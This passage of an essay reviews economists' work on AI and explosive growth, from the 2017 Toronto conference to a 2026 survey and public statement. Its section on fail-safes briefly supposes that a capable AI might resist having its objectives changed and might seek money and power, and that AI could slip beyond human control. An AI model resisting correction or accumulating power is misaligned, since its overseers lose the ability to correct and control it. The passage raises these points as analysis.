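Comfort beats animals by two votes to one, animals beat growth, and growth beats comfort, so these votes would give the machines no consistent instruction.

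Arrow's theorem supports less than Francois claimed. It considers only how people rank options at a single moment, not how strongly they feel or how their values change. A utilitarian rule that adds up everyone's welfare avoids the theorem's result if people can measure and compare welfare, and Francois's own 2035 example uses such a rule. The theorem also applies to human parliaments, so it gives no reason to prefer human deliberation to a machine's calculation. Somebody must still choose the rule for weighing people's wishes, and that choice is itself a value judgment. Changing values and the need for public consent are better reasons than Arrow's theorem for people to keep revisiting that choice.

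### The assumption about fail-safes

Francois assumed that people would find fail-safes to stop rogue machines, and cited *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Carvalho, however, Bostrom warned that using trusted AI systems to control dangerous ones would fail if one system gained a lead that the others could not overcome.

The assumption is also too weak for the argument. The machines in the animal example are doing exactly what people asked them to do in 2035, so they are not rogue. A fail-safe that responds to threats to human welfare would never activate. People also need to be able to change the objectives of machines that are working as designed. A capable machine might resist this, because pursuing a new objective would achieve less of its current one. Carvalho describes a related danger, that an AI may seek money and power because they help with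 almost any goal.

Economists who write about taxing AI face the same difficulty. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their policies would be irrelevant if AI took control, and they assume that it does not. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asked why AI systems beyond human control would let people tax them at all. Both of Francois's arguments also depend on people keeping control, and he did not explain how they would.

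### How much work this would create

Francois wrote that human decision-making here would be irreplaceable "almost by definition". This is plausible for the final decision. A machine might predict very accurately what citizens would conclude after a long debate, but the citizens would still have to decide whether to accept its prediction as their choice.

It is less plausible for investigating and explaining, because these are cognitive tasks and the argument assumes that machines do all such tasks better. Francois replied that the machines helping with this work would need human guidance, because the protocols they followed would themselves be under discussion. Trust may be a stronger reason to involve people. Whoever explains the machines to voters can influence the vote, so citizens might want human investigators even if machines were more skilled. They would be paying for the investigators'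 independence, and a fairly small number of investigators might be enough.

Francois imagined a world in which "most human labor" consists of these political tasks. That could be true even if people did very little work in total. If each of 250 million adults spent an hour a week learning about the machines and voting on their objectives, that would equal about 6 million full-time jobs, or one for every 40 adults. Choosing representatives by lot, as Carvalho suggests, would require far fewer people. Francois expected inclusive societies, where everyone has a say, to have the most of this work. If the machines' owners kept both the income and the decisions, most people would own no machines and have none of this work to do.

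Somebody would also have to pay for it, probably out of the machines' income. Weinzierl prefers subsidized work to a large basic income, and suggests supporting tasks that people find meaningful as well as new ones in areas such as space development. Korinek and Lockwood are more skeptical. They cite research showing that governments should require work in return for payments only if the work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to do it, such as social ties or political stability. Overseeing the machines might qualify, since one citizen's careful checking would benefit everyone else.

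## Other views at the conference on machines that surpass people

Francois assumed that machines would one day do every task better than people. Earlier that morning, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had given reasons to believe this. Other speakers worked out how such machines would affect wages, and some were more puzzled that productivity was hardly growing while AI was improving quickly.

### Kahneman on what computers could do

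Kahneman was discussing a paper by Colin Camerer, a behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology. Camerer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, compared human judgment to a machine-learning program that overfits, or treats accidents in past cases as patterns that will recur. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, agreed only partly, because he thought people and software become overconfident in different ways. But he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do.

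He saw the brain as a computer. It is "made of meat", noisy and very efficient, but there is no magic in it, so with enough data a machine should eventually be able to do whatever a brain does. He thought AI had many limitations in 2017 because it was new, since deep learning had taken off only about eight years earlier. Progress had also been faster than expected. People had thought AI would need ten years to win at Go, but it took an order of magnitude less time.

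This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they could be built or how much they would cost. A machine that matched a brain but cost a thousand times as much would leave the economy mostly unchanged.

Kahneman's argument about noise has more evidence behind it. People often give different answers when they see the same case twice. Psychologists have asked clinicians to make many predictions, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's predictions without using data on what happened to the patients. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does because it applies the clinician's own rule without the noise. Suppose the rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, but half of the variance in the clinician's predictions is noise. The clinician's predictions then have a correlation of only 0.35 with the outcome, while the equation's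 predictions have a correlation of 0.5. Kahneman concluded that organizations should replace people with algorithms whenever they can.

The clinical evidence concerns repeated predictions that someone can later check. Much of the work that matters for growth, such as choosing a research question, doesn't consist of many similar cases, so there would be little data to fit the equation to.

Kahneman also rejected the idea that people would keep the job of deciding what outcomes are worth. The day before, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had presented a paper that separated prediction, which AI improves, from "judgment", their word for working out the payoffs of different actions. Kahneman replied that a program could watch someone's choices, remove the noise, and choose better on that person's behalf. But such a program would have to distinguish noise from a change of mind. When the citizens in Francois's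 example begin to care more about animals, their first few unusual choices would look like errors to the program.

On the first day, Yann LeCun had said that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Kahneman thought this was probably wrong, because an expressive face, especially a baby-shaped one, easily moves people. He expected many old people to prefer a friendly robot's care to that of their own children. He finished with a story about a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two people and a robot, and who had asked him how the robot would differ. Kahneman answered that it would reason better about statistics, have more emotional intelligence, and be wiser, meaning that it would take a broader view of decisions. He presented these last points as things he could imagine and did not support them with evidence like the clinical studies.

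### Korinek and Stiglitz on wages

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz presented their paper that afternoon. In slides from a later talk under the same title, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, contrasted people who expect AI to be one more wave of automation with people who expect it to replace us at thinking, after which human labor would be redundant. The written version, by Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, models the second possibility with one equation:

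Y = F(K, H + M)

H is human labor and M is machine labor. Adding them means a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. K is traditional capital, such as buildings and equipment, which both kinds of worker need.

Suppose an economy has 100 people and 100 units of capital, and produces 100 units of output, of which workers get two thirds. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.67, and the machine's owner receives almost exactly that amount. But labor is now slightly more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall by a third of a percent. The 100 people together lose 0.22, and the owners of traditional capital gain 0.22 without having done anything. If the economy adds 100 machine workers and no other capital, wages fall by 21 percent and the income of capital owners rises by 59 percent.

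The loss in wages need not last, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital. Once capital has grown as much as total labor, wages are back where they started. From then on, the economy grows by adding machines and capital together, as in the chapter's Example 1. Workers' share of income falls toward zero even though their pay doesn't fall. Korinek and Stiglitz use "singularity" for the date when machines become cheap enough to start fully replacing people, a weaker sense of the word than either of the chapter's two types.

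Workers do lose permanently if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. The next table is for a Cobb-Douglas economy with a constant human workforce, where land earns 10 percent of income, traditional capital 30 percent and labor 60 percent.

| Capital and total labor | Output | Income of human workers | Income of landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 100 | 60 | 10 |
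| 10 times as much | 794 | 48 | 79 |
| 1,000 times as much | 50,119 | 30 | 5,012 |

In the last row, the economy is 500 times richer, but its workers earn half what they used to. They may be even worse off than that, because they also need land to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz expected wealthy owners to take the best locations in cities and leave workers with longer commutes.

### Compensating the workers

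The table also shows why Korinek and Stiglitz were fairly optimistic about redistribution. Restoring workers' old income would take 30 units, or 0.6 percent of what the landowners receive. Taxing land to fund this wouldn't shrink the economy, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

They made a similar case for taxing the windfall that goes to existing capital when machine workers arrive. Such a tax has the drawbacks of any one-time levy on capital, and the government would also have to distinguish old capital from new.

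Korinek and Stiglitz based their argument for compensating workers on insurance. People who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would want to insure against being replaced by machines, and in a perfect market they could. The winners would then be contractually required to pay the losers. Nobody sells this insurance, partly because the contracts would have had to exist before anyone had a clear idea of AI. On this view, a government that compensates workers makes up for the missing insurance market. This is a response to efficiency objections to redistribution, but it gives the winners no motive to pay, and Korinek and Stiglitz left the politics to others.

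If redistribution is expensive, it may be impossible for an innovation to make everyone better off, and the workers who lose have good reason to oppose it. Korinek and Stiglitz thought the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted machines, were rational in this sense. They added that innovators who depend on a democratic majority would be wise to share their gains.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that new technology can hurt everybody if markets work badly. In their account of the Great Depression, better farming methods drove down food prices and farm incomes. Farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities, and they bought less of what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. Many economists put more weight on money and banking in explaining the Depression.

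### Superhuman machines and Malthus

The last part of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper is about machines more intelligent than people. They cited surveys in which the median AI expert expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, and most experts gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving this century. Korinek and Stiglitz took these predictions seriously enough to work through two scenarios.

In the first scenario, people use technology to make themselves more intelligent. Those who can pay become far more productive than everyone else and might eventually amount to a separate species. Korinek and Stiglitz compared such enhancement to health care, which some countries treat as a right and others sell to whoever can afford it.

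In the second scenario, AI systems act for themselves, and people cannot or do not own them. The systems compete with people for resources, as Thomas Malthus in 1798 described human populations competing for food. An AI "reproduces" by turning energy, silicon and metal into more computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a budget that supports one AI today will support about a thousand after 20 years, while the cost of raising a child will hardly change.

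At first people benefit, because AI makes most things cheaper and mainly uses resources that people have little need for. Later its demand raises the price of land and energy. The human population could fall without anyone starving, because more and more people decide they can't afford children.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggested reserving scarce resources for people. People already own most of these resources, so a law could forbid them to sell to AI. Because energy gets used up, people would need permanent rights to a supply of it, or an income that rises with its price. People would be tempted to sell, since AI could make better use of the resources and would outbid any human buyer.

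This proposal has the same gap as Francois's fail-safes, because it requires the machines to respect people's ownership of land in a scenario that begins with people unable to assert ownership of the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged this in a footnote. They also noted that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun, so the shortage could be a long way off.

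### What human work is worth when computers can copy it

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale returned to the wage question and disagreed that labor would be redundant. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every useful kind of work with computers, given enough computing power. An economy can have AGI in this sense and still lack the computers to use it everywhere. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised this definition because it allows a rigorous argument about AGI's effects.

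Restrepo distinguished *bottleneck* work, which must keep increasing for growth to continue indefinitely, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, doing science and feeding people. Supplementary work includes hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics. As computing power grows, computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise that work would limit growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

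From then on, a worker is worth the computing power they save. Suppose that copying a translator's work takes 100 units of computing power, and that each unit adds $300 a year to output when used elsewhere. The translator's pay tends toward $30,000 a year, because firms would use computers instead if it were higher and hire translators to free up computers if it were lower. If computing power then grows a thousandfold, output grows about a thousandfold, but the translator still earns $30,000. The supplementary work that people keep pays less than it would cost to copy, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

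If better software halves the computing power needed for every task, copying the translator takes 50 units, but each unit produces twice as much, so the translator's pay stays at $30,000. If only translation software improves, translators' pay falls.

Labor's share of income goes to zero because human work becomes a tiny part of all the computation in the economy. Restrepo put the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, which is equal to at most 100,000 brains. If computers' capacity doubled every ten months, the rate that Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, it would equal 8 billion brains after 14 to 19 years. Labor could then receive at most half of income, assuming that computers could do all the bottleneck work by then and needed about one brain's worth of computing for each person's job. Another ten doublings, or about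 eight years, would reduce the maximum to 0.1 percent.

Restrepo also proved that workers as a group earn more with AGI than they did before it. In the proof, a few workers move to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to for their old pay. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so moving them cannot raise total output. Their pay outside the zone must therefore be at least their old wage.

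The result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the proof compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all. Wages could rise far above that level and then drop when computers take over the last hard tasks, and total wages sometimes drop in Restrepo's own account of a sudden transition. Second, the zone would need land, and AI firms would compete for it, as Restrepo acknowledged. Workers could then lose income, as in the table above, where their income halves. Wages and land income together still rise in that table, from 70 to 5,042, which agrees with Restrepo's claim that people as a whole gain if they own the land.

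Restrepo's model has no singularity even when computers do all the science. If computing power grows 30 percent a year and 1−φ is 3, output grows at a constant 40 percent a year. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in the chapter's model output is used to build more machines, so his result is not evidence against the chapter's.

The title comes from the end of the paper, where Restrepo wrote that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that with AGI "we would not be missed".

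### Cowen on energy, land and status

Tyler Cowen of George Mason University discussed Korinek and Stiglitz's paper in Toronto. In his published comment, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he also concluded that natural resources would matter more. If robots can make robots, and software can invent products and organize their production, energy and possibly land will limit output. Education might then pay very little. Countries with plenty of energy would do well, and so might countries with secure property rights, such as Singapore, if good institutions are the scarce input.

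Korinek and Stiglitz treated land mainly as something to tax, whereas Cowen was more interested in who would own it. If AI made most goods very cheap, people could live on wealth instead of wages, so a government might give everyone some land, a grant at birth or shares in a national investment fund. Cheap goods could also help poor countries, as mobile phones had in Africa. But companies that employ hardly anyone have no reason to move production to low-wage countries. African countries might then never industrialize as Japan and South Korea did, and voters in rich countries seldom support large transfers to distant countries.

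Cowen suggested Brunei and Qatar as examples of life with little work. Their citizens get a lot of money from the government while foreigners do much of the labor, which is economically similar to having robots do it. Both are stable monarchies. The people who control the oil can buy off possible opponents early, and there is no strong middle class to restrain them. Norway also has oil, but Cowen thought it a poor comparison because without oil it would still be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark.

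These two small countries show that a government can pay its citizens generously for decades without giving them much say. That is a problem for anyone who expects public ownership of the machines to keep power widely shared. Two countries are limited evidence, however, and both were monarchies before they sold any oil.

Cowen doubted that money would be enough, even if people received it. Citizens of Qatar and Brunei have high incomes, but some outside observers doubt that they are fulfilled. He thought governments might also have to redistribute status, including the sense of having a meaningful job. Invented jobs could provide status, but they would lower it if everyone could see that they were invented. He added that economists had done hardly any work on the question.

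### Why productivity was not rising

On the first morning, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had begun with the opposite problem, which was that productivity growth had slowed even as computers became more capable. American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth slowed in nearly every other rich country too. Meanwhile, computers had learned to recognize images and speech about as well as people on standard tests.

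Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, considered four explanations for why productivity growth had slowed despite high hopes for AI. The hopes might be false. The statistics might miss the gains, although earlier statistics also missed gains, and several studies had found the problem too small to explain the slowdown. A few firms might be capturing the benefits and wasting resources in the fight over them. Or the gains might take time to appear, which was the explanation the three economists preferred.

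Their first piece of evidence was that slow growth in one decade hardly predicts growth in the next. In American data since 1948, growth over the previous ten years explains less than 1 percent of the variation in growth over the following ten. The rest of their evidence was historical. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after the key inventions. The big gains came only when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of materials. Online shopping was 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999, when excitement about it was at its height, and took nearly two more decades to approach 10 percent.

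The delay can also make productivity look worse than it is. If a firm where 100 workers make 100 units moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, measured output falls to 90, because nobody counts the new procedures as output. A few years later the same 100 workers make 120 units, and statisticians credit all of the increase to better technology, although some of it is the return on the earlier investment. A graph of this error dips and then rises like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thanked Lawrence Summers for suggesting the comparison with a J-curve. Summers also sat on the policy panel that closed the first day of the conference. Less than two weeks later, Cowen (2017) linked to videos of the conference on the blog Marginal Revolution.

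Brynjolfsson and his coauthors were optimists at this conference, but the gains they calculated were modest. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years, productivity would grow an extra 0.17 percentage points a year. Replacing 60 percent of call center workers would add about 0.1 points. Raising annual productivity growth from 1.3 percent back to 2.8 percent would take roughly six pairs of changes this size at once. They expected larger gains, which they couldn't quantify, from the inventions that AI would make possible.

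An explanation based on delay is hard to refute because it predicts slow growth until growth speeds up. The historical parallel is also less close than it seems. Productivity growth rose to 2.7 percent a year between 1933 and 1940 after an earlier slowdown, but the economy was then recovering from the Depression.

Joel Mokyr, who spoke about economic history, agreed that there was no technological reason for growth to slow. According to the NBER's summary, he was more worried about institutions.

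### The paradox since 2017

Nobody has settled the question yet. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls AI the most promising general-purpose technology of this era, as Brynjolfsson and his coauthors had argued it would be. The NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reported clear gains in experiments and in some businesses, and cited the Brynjolfsson paper to explain why gains might take longer to appear in national figures. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth.

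According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Rock thinks recent productivity figures already reflect gains from the deep learning of the 2010s, but that generative AI is too new to have affected them. If he is right, deep learning took around ten years to raise productivity, less time than electricity took.

Even a clear rise in output per hour would need careful interpretation. RAND points out that a temporary surge of investment can raise labor productivity without any lasting improvement in technology. An economy could look more productive just because it is buying many computers.

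### Henderson and Autor on the workers in between

Rebecca Henderson of Harvard, the discussant for the productivity paper, found its explanation plausible and thought the delay could be longer than its authors expected. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, Henderson (2019) was pleased to see economists take organizational habits seriously. Twenty-five years earlier, she had submitted a paper on how old habits handicap established firms, and the journal's editor compared it to claiming that the moon is made of green cheese.

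Henderson worried that AI might put people out of work faster than society could retrain or relocate them. A senior executive at one of the largest accounting firms had told her that the firm planned to hire 75 percent fewer graduates within four or five years, because AI would do much of the auditing. Driving, which AI could also automate, was one of the most common occupations. If millions of people lost their jobs that quickly, she expected a public backlash that might slow AI down considerably. Unlike the bottlenecks in the chapter, this one would result from the success of automation.

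David Autor and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University studied whether productivity growth destroys jobs, using evidence from 19 countries over more than 35 years. According to the NBER summary, employment in an industry reliably falls when the industry becomes more productive, but national employment generally grows. Cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend elsewhere, which creates more jobs than were lost. Farming and manufacturing shrank while services grew.

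The new jobs were often different from the old ones. Services employ a larger share of highly skilled workers, so demand shifted toward those workers even though total demand for labor didn't fall. A laid-off factory worker could therefore be worse off even if the total number of jobs in the country grew.

These results are consistent with Korinek and Stiglitz. In the decades Autor and Salomons studied, the extra spending went to services that machines could not provide. If machines could provide those too, people would still spend the money, but firms could meet the new demand with more machines.

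## How open economists were to explosive growth, in 2017 and since

An economist can be open to explosive growth by modeling it, giving it a serious probability, spending working time on it, or treating it as a danger to prepare for. These don't always go together. Nordhaus modeled a singularity in detail and concluded that it was probably a century away. Someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely might still want governments to prepare for one.

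### The evidence from Toronto

The Toronto conference was strongest on modeling. Leading growth theorists turned ideas from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, none of them economists, into equations that other economists could check and correct. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's draft of September 1, 2017, the section on singularities fills about ten of the 43 pages before the references. Korinek and Stiglitz also modeled machines that fully replace human workers.

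Economists said much less about how likely explosive growth was. Aghion and his coauthors asked whether the conditions for a singularity were plausible, but gave arguments on each side and no number. Francois accepted that machines would one day do every task better than people, and Kahneman saw no limit to what AI could do. Neither view amounts to a forecast of explosive growth, because very capable machines don't guarantee it in the chapter's models. Korinek and Stiglitz took their dates for human-level AI from surveys of AI experts. Nordhaus was the only economist of the period with a definite estimate for the economy.

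Few people were working on the subject. Of the fourteen papers on the program, only the growth paper and Korinek and Stiglitz's clearly addressed it, and most of the others dealt with more familiar topics such as trade, privacy and competition. But the organizers had given speakers topics close to their expertise, so the count reflects the organizers' plan as well as the speakers' interests.

Hardly anyone treated explosive growth as a danger. Aghion and the two Joneses cited Yudkowsky for the mathematics of an intelligence explosion but left out his warnings about it. The main harm they discussed in this part of the paper was that poor countries might be unable to borrow enough to buy superintelligent machines. Rich countries would then concentrate on inventing new products while poor ones used scarce researchers to learn how to copy those products, and the gap between the two would widen.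 Francois worried about who would own the machines but assumed people would find fail-safes for the dangerous ones. Korinek and Stiglitz went furthest, describing a scenario in which AI systems that nobody owns compete with people for land and energy.

### How the growth paper changed between drafts

The drafts give some idea of how comfortable Aghion, Jones and Jones were with the subject. They finished the first draft twelve days before the conference opened and dated the next one September 11, two days before the opening. They dated a revision December 22, after they had heard the audience's comments.

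| | September 1 | September 11 | December 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the section on singularities | Sixth of seven | Sixth of seven | Fourth of seven |
| Objections to a singularity | Three | Four | Four |
| Baumol's cost disease in the abstract | Absent | Growth "is constrained" | Growth "may be constrained" |
| Introduction suggests AI may exceed human creativity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conclusion warns that bottlenecks may limit explosive growth | No | Yes | Yes |

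Most of the added caution dates from the ten days between the two September drafts. In the first draft, the sentence about growth depending on what is essential and hard to improve appeared only among the objections to a singularity. By September 11, a version of it was in the abstract. The authors had also added the creative destruction objection and its appendix, in which AI could end growth. The audience had not yet heard the paper, so its hostility cannot have caused these changes, though the authors may have anticipated it. They may also have run out of time in the first draft, since creative destruction was Aghion's own subject and the appendix took some work.

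The December revision made singularities more prominent but also put more emphasis on limits to growth. It moved singularities ahead of the sections on firms and capital shares, directly after the models of automated research, and the printed chapter kept that order. But the introduction now named Baumol's cost disease as one of two main themes and said it could prevent explosive growth. The conclusion added that AI might slow or even end growth.

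The authors also cut a sentence from the introduction about AI perhaps replacing even the most skilled researchers. The cut may mean little, since they shortened the whole passage and also removed remarks about flying drones and copying technology. The phrase "(theoretical) possibility", which critics of the chapter's tone like to quote, was in the conclusion from the first draft onward.

### The Unjournal reviews

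The Unjournal's 2023 reviews are the most careful public assessment of how the chapter handles radical outcomes. Reviewers score a paper from 0 to 100 and give a range they are 90 percent confident in. Benzell gave the chapter 80 overall (70 to 90), and Trammell gave it 92 (80 to 100). Both scored its methods at 80, and they rated its relevance to global priorities at 90 and 92. On a separate scale for the quality of journal a paper deserves, Benzell put it one step below the top and Trammell put it at the top.

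Benzell liked the chapter's first half best. He thought the way its model produces the more extreme kind of singularity was an important innovation, including over Nordhaus. The section on firms disappointed him, as it lists possible effects of AI without a model to organize them. One of these effects is that companies would decentralize, and Benzell asked why AI wouldn't be just as likely to favor central control and very large firms. He did not complain that the chapter was too timid about explosive growth.

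Trammell complained that the chapter "somewhat deemphasizes the most radical growth possibilities", and that the authors' choices of what to include and leave out tended to favor outcomes that preserve the Kaldor facts. His best example was the chapter's failure to state its strongest result, the Type II explosion under full automation. He also pointed out that the objections come last and that the conclusion has only one paragraph on explosive growth, most of which explains why it may not happen. He found the treatment of obstacles uneven too, because the authors discussed bottlenecks that could hold back automation but never considered that similar bottlenecks might hold back firms that tried to steal one another's ideas.

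The charge fairly describes the text, and the drafts support it, since the authors kept adding warnings but never added the strongest result. But some of the caution was justified, because the estimate of φ for the whole economy was low and the authors preferred an elasticity below one. A paper that opened with the infinite-output result would have had to add these qualifications right away.

Trammell also suggested that the authors may have been reticent because they expected economists to dismiss any model in which capital completely replaces labor. People have predicted since the Luddites that machines would make workers useless, and they have been wrong each time, so the authors may have thought economists were tired of such predictions. But Trammell immediately gave evidence against this explanation by pointing out that Francois had readily accepted the idea of machines that can do everything.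 He overstated this evidence a little by describing Francois as accepting that such machines were near. Francois had allowed that they might be many generations away, which is easier for an economist to accept in public.

In their general reply, Aghion, Jones and Jones thanked both reviewers for their "many excellent points" and said "we agree with them all". We can infer little about their motives from such a polite blanket statement, though taken literally it concedes that they played down the radical outcomes. The simplest explanation may be the one they gave for the chapter's wide scope, that three economists with different interests had enjoyed putting everything into one paper.

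Trammell harshly criticized the chapter's emphasis but thought it took explosive growth more seriously than any other economics publication to that point. He was well placed to judge, having assessed about 30 papers on the economics of AI for a literature review. His remark also reflects poorly on the profession, because more than five years had passed since the Toronto conference.

### The modest forecasts of 2024

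Economists began forecasting the effects of AI in earnest after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of the best-known estimates were small. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarize several in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it could affect were of little value or too hard to automate reliably. That year, Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure between 0.5 and 1.3 points, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating.

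Acemoglu's figure implies that AI would make the economy 0.7 percent more productive over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's range implies a gain of 5 to 14 percent, a large difference by the standards of growth economics. Even at the top of that range, AI would raise American productivity growth by nearly as much as it had fallen after 2004, which is far short of explosive growth.

The equations for infinite output that Aghion helped write don't contradict his later forecast of an extra percentage point of growth, because he was asking different questions. The chapter worked out what would happen if machines took over most or all tasks, whereas Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, could do with additional software. They also expected the gains to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas, which is what the chapter's models imply.

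However, a forecast based on GPT-4 assumes that AI will stay at roughly that model's level for a decade, and AI passed that level long ago. By late 2026, models were designing AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. The 2024 estimates may have been reasonable for the technology of the time, but they were not evidence about what much better AI would do.

Other researchers asked about much better AI and got very different answers. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI becomes able to replace human labor broadly. Korinek modeled an economy with such AI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapsed. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035. These forecasts are hard to compare because each combines a guess about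 what AI will be able to do with a guess about how the economy will respond.

### The 2025 conference at Stanford

In September 2025 the NBER removed the first of those guesses by holding a conference at Stanford where it asked authors to assume that AI would transform the economy and to work out the consequences for their own fields. The Toronto organizers had invited people to speculate about a technology that might matter. At Stanford, an economist could study a world with hardly any human work without first persuading colleagues that it was coming. If Trammell was right about why the 2017 authors held back, starting from that assumption was a good way to remove the reason.

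This led to far more work on the subject, including papers by Restrepo on wages, Korinek and Lockwood on taxes, and Benjamin Jones on research. A whole meeting was now devoted to topics that had taken up parts of a few papers in 2017.

The conference is much weaker evidence of what economists believed, because an author can accept an assumption for the sake of a paper without endorsing it. The assumption also didn't lead everyone to explosive growth. Restrepo's model had steady growth, and bottlenecks came up frequently.

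### What economists forecast when asked

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026, asking them to put numbers on their beliefs. The final sample included 69 economists, mostly specialists in AI or in growth and technology. They also surveyed AI experts from companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists were paid by the hour.

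The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent.

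The respondents then forecast average annual American GDP growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
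| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5 percent is somewhat optimistic, since the two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues found were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. In the last column, even assuming that machines had become better than people at most things by 2030, the median economist expected growth two decades later to be lower than the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. By 2050 the economy would be about 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast, which is a big gain but far smaller than the growth explosions in the chapter.

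Weak links alone can't explain a growth forecast as low as 3.5 percent. Suppose ρ is −1 and machines are plentiful. If people's share of tasks fell from 20 to 5 percent over 25 years, maximum output would rise 16-fold, or by almost 12 percent a year. Anyone who expects 3.5 percent must also think firms will adopt AI slowly or machines will stay scarce. This fits the reasons the economists gave in writing. They most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity, and also cited shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

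These are serious reasons for a delay, and survey respondents had been told that regulation and social norms could slow adoption. But the reasons are less convincing for the late 2040s, some twenty years after robots have become as cheap and reliable as workers. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas in the rapid scenario AI could do much of the redesigning.

The median also leaves out the economists' considerable uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecast ranges for the rapid scenario and found a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 8.4 percent in the late 2040s. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 1.4 percent chance of both. This estimate is crude because economists who expect rapid progress may also expect AI to have larger effects, and because AI could reach the same level after 2030. Still, it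 suggests that the economists regarded very fast growth as possible but unlikely.

The survey by Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI will become. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had argued the opposite. A disagreement about economic effects is harder to resolve than one about capabilities, because better AI won't settle it until those effects have had time to appear.

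The economists who took part in the survey were younger, more often European and less widely cited than those invited, though weighting the answers for experience and location made little difference. Only two belonged to the group the researchers had recruited for being well known. The survey also can't show whether economists have become more open to explosive growth since the Toronto conference, because there is no 2017 figure to compare with. The earlier surveys that Karger and colleagues discuss all date from 2024 or later.

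### The statement of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers published an 88-word statement on AI and the economy. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organized it, and more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed by the day it came out. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that it had close to 2,000 signatories two days later. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed.

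The statement says that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and warns of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. Its last sentence, which MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) gives in full, calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and build institutions that steer it toward complementing people.

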